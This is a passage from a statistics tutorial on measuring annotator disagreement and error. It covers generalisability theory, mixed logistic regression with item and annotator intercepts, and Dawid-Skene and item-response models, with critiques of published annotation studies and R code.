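where $V_{\text{item}}$ and $V_{\text{rem}}$ are the variances for items and the remainder. With three annotators this is 0.44/(0.44 + 0.22), or 0.67. Six annotators halve the error to 0.11 and raise reliability to 0.80, the conventional target.

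Absolute scores are another matter. Suppose the project removes every comment with a score of at least 3.5. If A worked alone, comments 1, 2 and 4 would go. If C worked alone, all four would stay. The error now includes the annotator variance $V_{\text{ann}}$:

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}} + (V_{\text{ann}} + V_{\text{rem}})/n}$$

This reliability is only 0.47 with three annotators and 0.64 with six.

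| Annotators per item | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The project therefore needs six annotators to rank comments reliably but 14 to apply a cutoff. Six are enough for ranking only in a crossed design, where the same annotators label every comment. If each comment has its own three annotators, one comment may get three severe people and another may get three lenient ones. Differences in severity then affect the order too, and the reliability of the ranking drops to 0.47, the same as for absolute scores.

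Neither coefficient measures correctness, because $V_{\text{item}}$ counts mistakes that all annotators share as signal.

Both formulas also assume that the results should generalise beyond the annotators hired. An analyst who cares only about those annotators could treat them as "fixed" and count their stable disagreements as part of what the panel measures. In a simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treating three language models as fixed raised the reliability of their ranking from 0.93 to 0.98 with no change in the ratings. The higher figure applies only to rankings from those three models. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that treating human annotators as fixed is rarely, if ever, appropriate.

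### An early use in annotation

Bayerl and Paul brought generalisability theory to language annotation in 2007. They reanalysed a 1991 study of phonetic transcription, in which teams wrote down speech sounds either broadly or in fine detail. The data covered 24 types of consonant, four teams and two kinds of speech material.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 34.2% |
| Type of consonant | 25.7% |
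| Consonant, detail and material together | 12.1% |
| Consonant and detail together | 10.9% |
| Team | 0.4% |

Agreement averaged 89 percent for broad transcriptions and 64 percent for narrow ones. Bayerl and Paul recommended broad transcription and extra training on difficult consonants, and saw no need to change how the project selected its teams.

Their conclusion that individual idiosyncrasies did not cause the unreliability goes further than the data allow. They analysed percentages of agreement, not the transcriptions. A small team component shows that agreement was about the same in every team. If each team contained one person who habitually heard a sound differently, agreement would fall in all four teams, and the team component would still be close to zero.

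Several of Bayerl and Paul's variance estimates were negative, including −3.1 for material, although a true variance cannot be below zero. The method subtracts an estimated error from an observed spread, as in the example with four comments, so the result can be negative when the real component is small. Bayerl and Paul followed the usual practice of setting such estimates to zero.

### A benchmark that needed more annotators

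Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied the theory to their own benchmark. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated all eight models' emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. The design was completely crossed and produced 6,960 ratings with none missing.

The annotators used the scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, barely above chance. Sadab and Sakhawat treated the eight models as fixed and divided the rest of the variance as follows:

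| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Residual | 32.6% |
| Annotators | 29.1% |
| Annotators and sentences together | 22.9% |
| Sentences | 7.3% |

The remaining 8 percent comes from interactions that involve the models. The study collected no repeat ratings, so the residual mixes situational noise with each annotator's stable reaction to a particular model's emojis for a particular sentence.

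The benchmark was meant to rank the models, and the largest shares of the variance matter least for ranking. An annotator who rates everything high raises all eight models' scores equally. The harmful component is the interaction between annotators and models, which reflects how far annotators prefer different models. It accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance, calculated from the mean squares that Sadab and Sakhawat report. But having the same annotators rate more sentences doesn't reduce it, because someone who prefers one model's style will keep preferring it.

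A standard test that averaged over the panel and then compared models sentence by sentence found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant. They put the reliability of the ranking at 0.34. With three annotators, no number of sentences would raise it to 0.80. They calculated that reaching 0.80 with 290 sentences would take 27 annotators.

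Even the figure of 27 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the observed differences between the models are all real. The average ratings of the eight models have a variance of about 0.014. If the models were equally good, disagreement among three annotators would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.023. The observed differences could therefore all be noise, and the usual estimate of the real variance between the models is negative. If the models don't differ, no number of annotators can rank them reliably.

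Dropping one annotator shows how fragile the ranking is. With all three, Gemma-3-27B came first.

| Annotator removed | Winner | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma-3-27B | 3 |
| A1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 |
| A2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4 |
| A3 | Mistral-Large | 8 |

The abstract states that the winner changes whenever any single annotator is removed, but in these results it changes in two of three cases.

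Sadab and Sakhawat also found a likely reason for the disagreement. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. Models that produced more emojis therefore did especially well with the first annotator. The variance components could show where the disagreement between annotators and models lay, but explaining it required a separate analysis of length.

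### How little a few annotators reveal

Sadab and Sakhawat had thousands of ratings but only three annotators, which also limits how well anyone can estimate the annotator variance. Each annotator has one general tendency. More ratings from the same three people measure their tendencies more precisely, but don't show how much that tendency varies among other annotators.

A standard formula gives the best case. Suppose the analyst could see each annotator's tendency directly, without any noise, and that tendencies follow a normal distribution. If the variance among $n$ annotators is $s^2$, the 95 percent interval for the variance in the population runs from

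$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{(n-1)s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

The denominators are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For four annotators they are 9.35 and 0.216, so the interval runs from 0.32 (3/9.35) to about 14 (3/0.216) times the estimate.

| Annotators | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
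|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.3 |

In practice the annotators' tendencies are also estimates, so the real intervals are wider. VariErr has 500 items but only four annotators, so the number of items does little to narrow the interval for annotator variance. If an analyst estimates a variance of 0.5 from four people, the interval runs from 0.16 to 7 even in the best case, where their tendencies are known exactly. On the log-odds scale, a variance of 0.16 would mean that annotators are fairly similar, while a variance of 7 would mean that some label almost everything correctly and others almost nothing.

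The simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, which contained 7,200 ratings, produces intervals of about this size. With only three language models as raters, the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, and the interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. For four wordings of the instructions, the estimate was 0.053, and the interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996.

A symmetric interval from software can hide the long upper tail. Ten Hove and colleagues reanalysed ratings of the communication skills of 29 student clinicians by six raters, two per student. They estimated a rater variance of 1.09, with an interval from −0.55 to 2.73. A variance cannot be negative, and the upper limit is probably too low. Even in the best case, the chi-squared formula for six raters gives an interval from about 0.4 to 6.6.

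An analyst with four annotators can still say which of them was most severe and correct their labels for severity. But a claim that annotators in general differ more than items do needs a larger panel. Even thirty annotators leave the variance uncertain by a factor of nearly two, and the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.8 to 1.34 times the estimate.

### More items or more annotators

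Studies seem to disagree about whether a fixed annotation budget is better spent on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two AI models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items.

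Much of the conflict comes from what the labels are for. Take the variances from the four comments and suppose a project wants to know only how offensive comments are on average. It can afford 1,000 labels. If 40 people all label the same 25 comments, the error variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{0.44}{25} + \frac{0.83}{40} + \frac{0.67}{1000} \approx 0.039$$

which is a standard error of 0.20 points. If 1,000 people each label a different comment, all three variances are divided by 1,000, and the standard error is 0.04. The scattered design is nearly five times as precise for the average. But it is useless for finding out why labels differ, because each label has its own item and its own annotator.

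Other goals require several labels on each item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of which they had made slightly worse, to find the cheapest design that would detect the difference. They resampled labels from real datasets, including DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. When they scored models by how closely each matched the distribution of labels on each item, the best design for DICES had 40 labels per item if the simulation ignored who gave each label, and 100 if it followed the same people across items. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the second design covers 10 conversations instead of 25.

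In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people had labelled each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues took account of these batches in their simulation, the best number of labels per comment on this measure rose from 9 to 20. These figures are rough, because the researchers tried no value between 10 and 20 and went up in steps of 20 after that. When they scored models only on whether the models matched the most common label, one label per comment was best in both simulations, but taking account of the batches raised the necessary budget from 500 labels to 2,500. An analyst who treats labels from the same person as independent will therefore tend to collect too few.

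Adding items stops helping when annotators disagree about the things the project wants to compare. Anand had language models score the answers of AI systems to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. Two of these model annotators scoring 30 questions ranked the systems with a reliability of 0.75, which one annotator needed 77 questions to match. One annotator could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. Replacing a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of model annotators needed for 0.80 from 18 to 3. A human project can test its guidelines in the same way before it hires more people.

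*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small crossed pilot for such decisions. In a test of whether chatbot responses were safe, Messing projected that using three model annotators and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using three annotators, five wordings and eight repeats of every judgment would cut it by another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. Repeats were a poor way to make the average more precise here, although they are the only way to isolate situational noise.

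Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the pilot need not have the same design as the main study. For the project with the offensive comments, 30 annotators could each label the same 100 comments once and 20 of those comments a second time, for a total of 3,600 labels. The 600 repeats would separate situational noise from interpretive difference, and having 30 annotators would keep the uncertainty about annotator bias within the limits in the table. The main study could then use as many annotators per comment as its purpose requires. The pilot's estimates will carry over only if the main study uses the same guidelines and draws its comments and annotators from the same populations, so a pilot with 30 office colleagues would be a poor guide to how much a crowd of strangers will disagree.

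## Modelling errors in categorical labels with mixed logistic regression

The hand calculation for the four comments needs numerical ratings and a complete table. In many labelling projects, the labels are categories and each annotator has seen only some of the items. Mixed logistic regression can estimate item and annotator variances from such data. It is "mixed" because it combines ordinary predictors, such as sentence length, with random intercepts for items and annotators.

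### From labels to a fitted model

The analyst first chooses a definition of error and codes every label as 1 if it is an error and 0 if it is not. The data then need one row per label:

| item | annotator | error | negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | C | 0 | 0 |

Annotator C never saw item 17, which is fine as long as annotators overlap on enough other items. The last column is an item feature, here whether the sentence contains a negation, so its value is identical in all rows for the same item.

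If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ makes an error on item $j$, the model without features is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + u_j + v_i$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the log-odds of an error for an average annotator on an average item. Hard items have a positive $u_j$, and error-prone annotators have a positive $v_i$. The analyst is mainly interested in the variances of these two sets of offsets. In the statistics program R, with the package lme4, the analyst would enter:

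```
m0 <- glmer(error ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator),
            family = binomial, data = labels)

m1 <- glmer(error ~ negation + length + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator),
            family = binomial, data = labels)
```

The term `(1 | item)` gives each item its own random intercept, and `family = binomial` selects the logistic model. `m1` adds two item features to `m0`. If the item variance is much smaller in `m1` than in `m0`, the features account for much of the variation in item difficulty.

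Both random intercepts should stay in the model when the analyst adds predictors, because leaving one out can make standard errors too small. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 annotators gave about 13,000 ratings of how offensive online comments are. With a random intercept for items only, most of the differences between demographic groups were statistically significant. Once they added an intercept for annotators, none was. The estimated differences hardly changed, but their standard errors more than tripled. For annotators aged 60 to 64, the estimate went from 0.20 to 0.19 while its standard error rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The model without annotator intercepts treats 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's age group. Leaving out the item intercept causes the same problem for estimates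 of the effects of item features.

### Why the outcome matters

Some researchers skip the first step and fit the model to the labels, so the variance shares describe variation in the labels rather than in errors. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, had four students score survey answers about COVID-19 from 0 (wrong) to 1 (fully correct). They fitted a linear mixed model to 17,305 scores and found that the survey question accounted for 33.7 percent of the variance, the annotator for 1.1 percent and the residual for 65.1 percent. They concluded that the difficulty of the questions shapes disagreement more than the annotators do.

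These shares can't support that conclusion. The question component would be large even if all four students had agreed on every score, because respondents knew more about some questions than others. The education gaps that Kellert and colleagues report also suggest that scores varied with respondents' knowledge. On how COVID-19 spreads, the average scores of the most and least educated groups differed by half the scale. Each of the 6,323 answers is also a separate item, but the model has no intercept for individual answers. Differences between good and bad answers to the same question therefore end up in the residual, together with any disagreement about them. The small annotator share does show that the four students were about equally severe.

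*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) models both kinds of outcome. HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a criterion. When the outcome was the judgment itself, met or not met, the 34 criteria accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance and the physicians for 2.4 percent. When the outcome was whether the physicians who judged a case disagreed, the criteria accounted for only 3.9 percent. A criterion that nearly every response meets contributes to the criteria's share of the variance in the first analysis but causes little disagreement.

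The first analysis left a residual of 81.8 percent, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency. But the residual also includes differences between responses, because their model has no intercept for the case, meaning one response judged on one criterion. Physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Physicians judging the same case, usually two of them, disagreed in only 22.5 percent of cases. By this comparison, about 36 percent of the variance lies between cases. The criteria explain 15.8 points of that, so roughly 20 points of the residual are differences between responses on which the physicians agreed.

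### Turning variances into shares

A logistic model has no estimated residual variance, so the analyst has to supply one before calculating shares. The usual method assumes that an error occurs whenever $\alpha + u_j + v_i$ plus a random draw is above zero. The draw comes from a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. The share for items is then

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{ann}} + 3.29}$$

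and the share for annotators has $V_{\text{ann}}$ on top. *General contextual effects on neglected tropical disease risk in rural Kenya* applies the same formula to infections that cluster in households and districts. It also mentions the objection that a hidden continuous scale is difficult to justify when the outcome is truly discrete. For labels the assumption is easier to accept, since annotators can come more or less close to making a mistake.

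The 3.29 is the same constant whether annotators repeat their labels perfectly or change half of them the next day, so a large remaining share is not evidence of situational noise.

The shares also depend on the scale, so a table of shares should include the scale used. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criteria's share of disagreement was 3.9 percent in a linear model of the zeros and ones but 6.9 percent on the log-odds scale. There is usually no simple formula for getting shares of the zeros and ones from a logistic model, as *Variance partitioning in multilevel models for count data* (2019) notes, so the analyst has to average over the random intercepts numerically.

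*A Multilevel Analysis of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Effect on Preterm Births in Georgia* criticises these shares for mixing variances from different scales and recommends the median odds ratio instead. To find it for annotators, imagine drawing two at random, giving them the same item and dividing the higher odds of an error by the lower. The median odds ratio is the median of this result over all possible pairs. *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects* gives the formula, where $V$ is the variance of the random intercepts:

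$$\exp\left(0.675\sqrt{2V}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that annotators do not differ, and a value of 2 means that the more error-prone of two annotators typically has twice the odds of an error. The calculation doesn't use the 3.29.

### The two VariErr models

Chew and colleagues fitted two sets of these models to VariErr. Under shared truth, an error is a label that differs from the consensus, and under individual truth it is a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. Chew and colleagues report the variances for the models without item features, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

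| Definition of truth | Source | Variance | Share on the log-odds scale | Median odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Items | 0.55 | 14% | 2.0 |
| Shared | Annotators | 0.09 | 2% | 1.3 |
| Shared | Trials | 0.05 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Individual | Items | 0.00 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Individual | Annotators | 1.41 | 30% | 3.1 |

Under shared truth, an average annotator has an 18 percent chance of an error on an average item. This rises to 32 percent on an item one standard deviation harder than average and falls to 9 percent on one that is one standard deviation easier. Annotators differ less than items, ranging from 14 to 23 percent. Under individual truth, items make little difference, but an annotator one standard deviation below average rejects 2 percent of their own labels, while one who is one standard deviation above average rejects 21 percent.

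Chew and colleagues infer that, under individual truth, disagreement mainly reflects stable annotator tendencies and not item difficulty. They conclude from this and a third model, of who accepts whose labels, that individual truth describes VariErr better. But one regression models departures from consensus and the other models self-rejections. The contrast between 14 and 30 percent therefore shows that the two are distributed differently, but it cannot show which definition of truth is right.

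The individual-truth variances are also less certain than they look. With four annotators, even the best-case interval for the 1.41 runs from about 0.45 to 20, or a share of 12 to 86 percent. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator variance may combine several mechanisms, since they had no data on expertise or conscientiousness. One such mechanism is how readily people admit mistakes.

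The item variance of zero is estimated from only about 195 self-rejected labels across 500 items. Most items had at most one, which leaves little evidence about whether errors cluster. Chew and colleagues warn that estimates may be at or near a boundary, such as zero, when data are sparse. The zero therefore means only that no clustering was detected. Neither item share applies to ordinary data, and neither do VariErr's error rates.

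### What the trials measure

The two "trials" are the plain and the adjusted consensus definitions applied to the same label, so the trial variance of 0.05 does not estimate situational noise, although Chew and colleagues interpret it that way.

The two rules give the same result if the annotator later upheld the explanation and opposite results if the annotator rejected it. Annotators upheld 1,712 of the 1,907 labels in the regression, so the rules differ on the other 195, or about 10 percent.

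Even these 195 reversals contribute to the trial variance only indirectly. The trial index has two values, so the model has one intercept for each scoring rule. A variance of 0.05 corresponds to intercepts of about +0.22 and −0.22, which would give error rates of about 22 percent under one rule and 15 percent under the other for an average item and annotator. The variance therefore measures how much stricter one rule is than the other. If a project used a single rule, this component would disappear without any change in how consistent the annotators were.

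Entering each label twice also distorts the item variance. Suppose items do not differ in difficulty, each item has four labels, and each label appears in two rows with the same code. Each row is then perfectly correlated with one of the other seven rows for its item and uncorrelated with the remaining six, so the average correlation within an item is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The model has no intercept for the individual label, so it can only attribute this correlation to the item.

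In VariErr the two codes differ for a tenth of the labels. If about a fifth of labels are errors, the correlation between the codes is about 0.7, and the average correlation within an item falls to about 10 percent. On the same scale of zeros and ones, the reported item variance of 0.55 amounts to about 8 percent, so the duplication alone could produce all of the item variance that Chew and colleagues found under shared truth. This is plausible because the consensus label has support by definition, which limits how many errors can concentrate on a few items.

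Only refitting the model can show how much of the item variance is real. An analyst should fit it separately to each scoring rule, with one row per label, and report both results. If both scoring rules have to stay in one model, a random intercept for each label will absorb the correlation between its two rows. Chew and colleagues recommend that future studies collect repeated judgments, which would give the trial term its intended meaning.

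### Ambiguity and error come from the same judgments

To find out what makes an item difficult, Chew and colleagues next replaced the item intercept with features of the text: word overlap between the two sentences, sentence length, a mismatch in negation, and overlap in names and in numbers. Only the negation mismatch had a significant effect, multiplying the odds of an error by 1.22. This model fitted worse than the one with item intercepts, with an AIC of 3,903 compared with 3,841. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

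When ambiguity was added to the model, AIC fell to 3,346 and the effect of negation disappeared. Ambiguous items had 9.05 times the odds of an error. For an average annotator, the chance of an error rose from about 6 percent on an unambiguous item to about 35 percent on an ambiguous one. Chew and colleagues conclude that errors on particular items come more from ambiguity of meaning than from the surface form of the text.

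But Chew and colleagues define ambiguity by the annotators' judgments, not by a feature of the text. They call an item ambiguous if the annotators, between them, accepted explanations for more than one label. They also use these judgments to find the consensus label.

If an annotator chooses contradiction, the consensus is neutral, and the annotator later stands by contradiction, the regression counts the label as an error in both trials. The annotator's approval also gives the item two accepted labels, which makes it ambiguous. Errors on unambiguous items can therefore only involve labels that their own annotators later rejected. These definitions produce a large odds ratio regardless of the sentences' content.

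The confidence interval, from 7.31 to 11.20, is too narrow as well. The model has no item intercept, so it treats all 3,814 rows as separate evidence about ambiguity, although there are only 500 items and every label appears twice.

Under individual truth, ambiguity has the opposite effect, with an odds ratio of 0.68 and an interval from 0.50 to 0.92. Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators found their own choices on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. This may be true, but the definitions again produce some of the effect. Suppose an annotator chooses a label that nobody else both chose and accepted. Accepting it makes the item ambiguous and the label correct, while rejecting it leaves the item unambiguous and makes the label an error. Here AIC improved by only 4.2, from 1,187.6 to 1,183.4, so there is little evidence of an effect beyond this overlap.

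In their appendix, Chew and colleagues describe this variable as a diagnostic derived from the annotations and write that including it "does not imply that ambiguity causes error". A fair reading of the 9.05 is that departures from consensus are concentrated on items where annotators accepted more than one label, which is nearly true by definition.

### Predictors measured apart from the labels

Borgohain and Mariathas measured how much this kind of overlap can matter. They predicted disagreement on a case from the quality of the response, which they measured as the share of physicians' judgments that the criterion was met. Disagreement was most common at middling quality, and the model had a pseudo-R² of 8.3 percent. (In logistic models, pseudo-R² is a rough counterpart to the share of variance explained.) When they left each case out of its own quality score, pseudo-R² fell to 3.0 percent.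 They note that some overlap may remain, because other cases can involve the same response.

They then used tags that physicians had separately assigned to 8,526 cases. Some questions had uncertainty that more information could reduce, for example because of missing context or an unclear phrase, while others had only genuine medical uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
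|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The tags had a pseudo-R² of only 3.4 percent, but they lead to a practical recommendation to add the missing context. Item variance alone could not have distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty. The result does not prove that missing context causes the disagreement, since underspecified questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

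In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) studied the same kind of task as VariErr and tested features that a program can read directly from the text, such as the words "not", "every" and "most". These words change which conclusions follow from a sentence, so they might lead annotators to different labels. Choi analysed 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI with 100 labels each and measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the labels split evenly.

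Classifying sentences into four groups by these words explained 3.3 to 3.6 percent of the variation in entropy between items. Choi's model with all 20 features explained 5.0 percent of the variation in held-out items. Among the sentence pairs also in VariErr, 40 percent of those with such words and 33 percent of the others had a label that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators had rejected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choi points out that ChaosNLI contains only pairs with low initial agreement, which limits how much variation there is to explain. Even so, these results make it less likely that an odds ratio of 9 reflects a property of the wording that a simple feature could capture.

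Outside this task, the evidence is mixed. Choi cites one 2026 study of offensive language in which text features predicted the variance of ratings moderately well (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45), and another of sentiment in tweets that found no meaningful association.

Maurer and colleagues combined text features with annotator traits in the largest of these analyses. They used four datasets of harmful language, with 327 general text features plus counts of offensive words. The annotator traits included age, gender and moral attitudes. Their models had random intercepts for both items and annotators, and a statistical penalty that pushed weak effects towards zero. In POPQUORN, seven effects remained nonzero: five text features, two combinations of a text feature with an annotator trait, and no trait on its own.

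The outcome in these models is the rating, so the caution about Kellert and colleagues applies again. If hateful words raise everyone's ratings, they explain why ratings differ between comments but not why annotators disagree about the same comment. The combinations are more relevant to disagreement. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. A model with only item and annotator intercepts would leave this interpretive difference in the residual.

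However, such effects may not hold for other annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from several countries, into two demographically similar halves and fitted the same model to each. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. An analyst who finds that a trait changes how people read certain items should repeat the analysis on a separate group of annotators.

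VariErr allows a similar check on ambiguity without any new labels. All 500 of its items come from ChaosNLI, so an analyst could replace the ambiguity variable with the entropy of the 100 crowdworkers' labels for each item. Those workers took no part in the judgments that define the consensus. In R, the model would be

```
glmer(error ~ crowd_entropy + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator),
      family = binomial, data = labels)
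```

with one row per label and one definition of error at a time. If items that divide the crowd also attract more errors here, the association can't come from counting the same votes twice.

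## Estimating the true category, annotator error rates and item difficulty together

Chew and colleagues treat every consensus label as certain in their shared-truth regression, but the consensus is least certain on the items that divide annotators. VariErr's sentence pair about students of human misery received two votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. If the three labels are equally common and each annotator is right 80 percent of the time, with the two possible mistakes equally likely, neutral has a probability of 0.80 and the other two labels have 0.10 each. If all four annotators had chosen neutral, its probability would be above 0.999. On one in five items like this one, an analyst who codes neutral as the truth will therefore record an error against an annotator who was right.

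If the annotators were right only 60 percent of the time and made each of the two possible mistakes 20 percent of the time, the probability of neutral would be 0.60. The analyst therefore needs the annotators' accuracies to estimate the true category, but can measure those accuracies only by comparing their labels with the true category.

### A table of error rates for each annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where the patient's true response was unknown. They estimate the truth and the error rates together, with a separate table of rates for each annotator. This invented table describes someone who labels comments:

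| True category | Annotator chooses "offensive" | Annotator chooses "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Not offensive | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This annotator is biased toward the label "offensive", so their "offensive" is weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that the comment is offensive by 0.95/0.30, or about 3. Their "not offensive" is much stronger evidence and divides the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

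Let $q_k$ be the share of items whose true category is $k$, and let $e^{(i)}_{kl}$ be the probability that annotator $i$ chooses label $l$ when the truth is $k$. The probability that item $j$ belongs to category $k$ is then proportional to

$$q_k \prod_i e^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label from annotator $i$ and the product runs over everyone who labelled the item. Multiplying the rates is correct only if annotators err independently of one another once the truth is fixed, an assumption that statisticians call conditional independence.

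To fit the model, the analyst starts with each item's vote shares as provisional probabilities and calculates every annotator's table from them. The analyst then uses the tables to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

One accurate annotator can outweigh two less accurate annotators who vote the other way. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 in both categories vote yes, no and no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability that the truth is yes is therefore 0.108/(0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72. On the log-odds scale, the first annotator's vote has a weight of 2.20, while the other two have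 weights of 0.85 and 0.41, which add up to 1.25.

The analyst then updates the tables with fractions of a label. This item adds 0.72 to the first annotator's count of correct labels and 0.28 to each of the others' counts. If the first annotator's count reaches 8.7 over ten items, their new estimated accuracy is 0.87.

With two categories, the model needs at least three annotators. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, and because the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, only seven of them are independent. This matches the model's seven unknowns, which are two error rates per annotator and the share of items that are truly positive. Two annotators give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Not every annotator has to label every item. The user's guide for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, describes the extension to incomplete data as relatively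 straightforward.

### Adding item difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model gives each annotator the same error rates on every item. In GLAD, the 2009 model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, the log-odds of a correct label are instead a product:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i s_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the annotator's ability, and $s_j$ is a positive number that is larger for easier items. As an item gets harder, $s_j$ approaches zero and everyone's accuracy approaches 50 percent, the accuracy of random guessing between two categories.

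Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on simulated labels from 50 annotators for 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard images, good annotators were right 95 percent of the time and bad ones 54 percent. The majority vote was wrong on 11.2 percent of images, Dawid-Skene on 8.4 percent and GLAD on 4.5 percent.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but a majority vote among so many good annotators would almost never be wrong. If the ratio was really 1 to 25, the majority vote would be wrong on about 10 percent of images, close to the reported figure. That would also explain Dawid-Skene's disadvantage, because it weights votes by accuracy averaged over all images. A bad annotator is right 77 percent of the time on average and a good one 97.5 percent, so Dawid-Skene gives a good annotator's vote about three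 times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, where the votes conflict, a good annotator's vote should get 18 times the weight.

GLAD's advantage on real images was smaller. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether 160 photographs showed smiles of genuine enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78 percent of the images, compared with 72 percent for the majority vote, a difference of ten images. Labeling every image "no" would have matched the experts on 64 percent.

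Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, go back to item response theory, where difficulty is subtracted from ability. Their full model gives the probability of a correct label as

$$c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+\exp[-a_j(\theta_{ik}-b_j)]}$$

Each item has a difficulty $b_j$, a discrimination $a_j$ (how sharply it separates able annotators from less able ones) and a guessing parameter $c_j$ (the accuracy of someone with very low ability). Each annotator has one ability for items that are truly positive and another for items that are truly negative. The first corresponds to sensitivity (the share of true positives that the annotator labels positive) and the second to specificity (the share of true negatives that they label negative).

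If $b_j$ and $c_j$ are 0 and $a_j$ is 1 for every item, this model becomes Dawid and Skene's model for two categories. If $a_j$ instead varies across items and each annotator has a single ability, it becomes GLAD. So what Whitehill and colleagues call difficulty is low discrimination in item response theory.

### Multiplying or subtracting difficulty

The two models make different predictions for a skilled annotator on a hard item. In this example, the skilled annotator has an ability of 3 and a weaker one has an ability of 1. The hard item reduces $s_j$ from 1 to 0.2 in the multiplying model and raises $b_j$ from 0 to 2 in the subtracting model. The subtracting model includes no guessing.

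| Annotator and item | Accuracy if difficulty multiplies | Accuracy if difficulty subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, ordinary item | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weaker, ordinary item | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Skilled, hard item | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Weaker, hard item | 0.55 | 0.27 |

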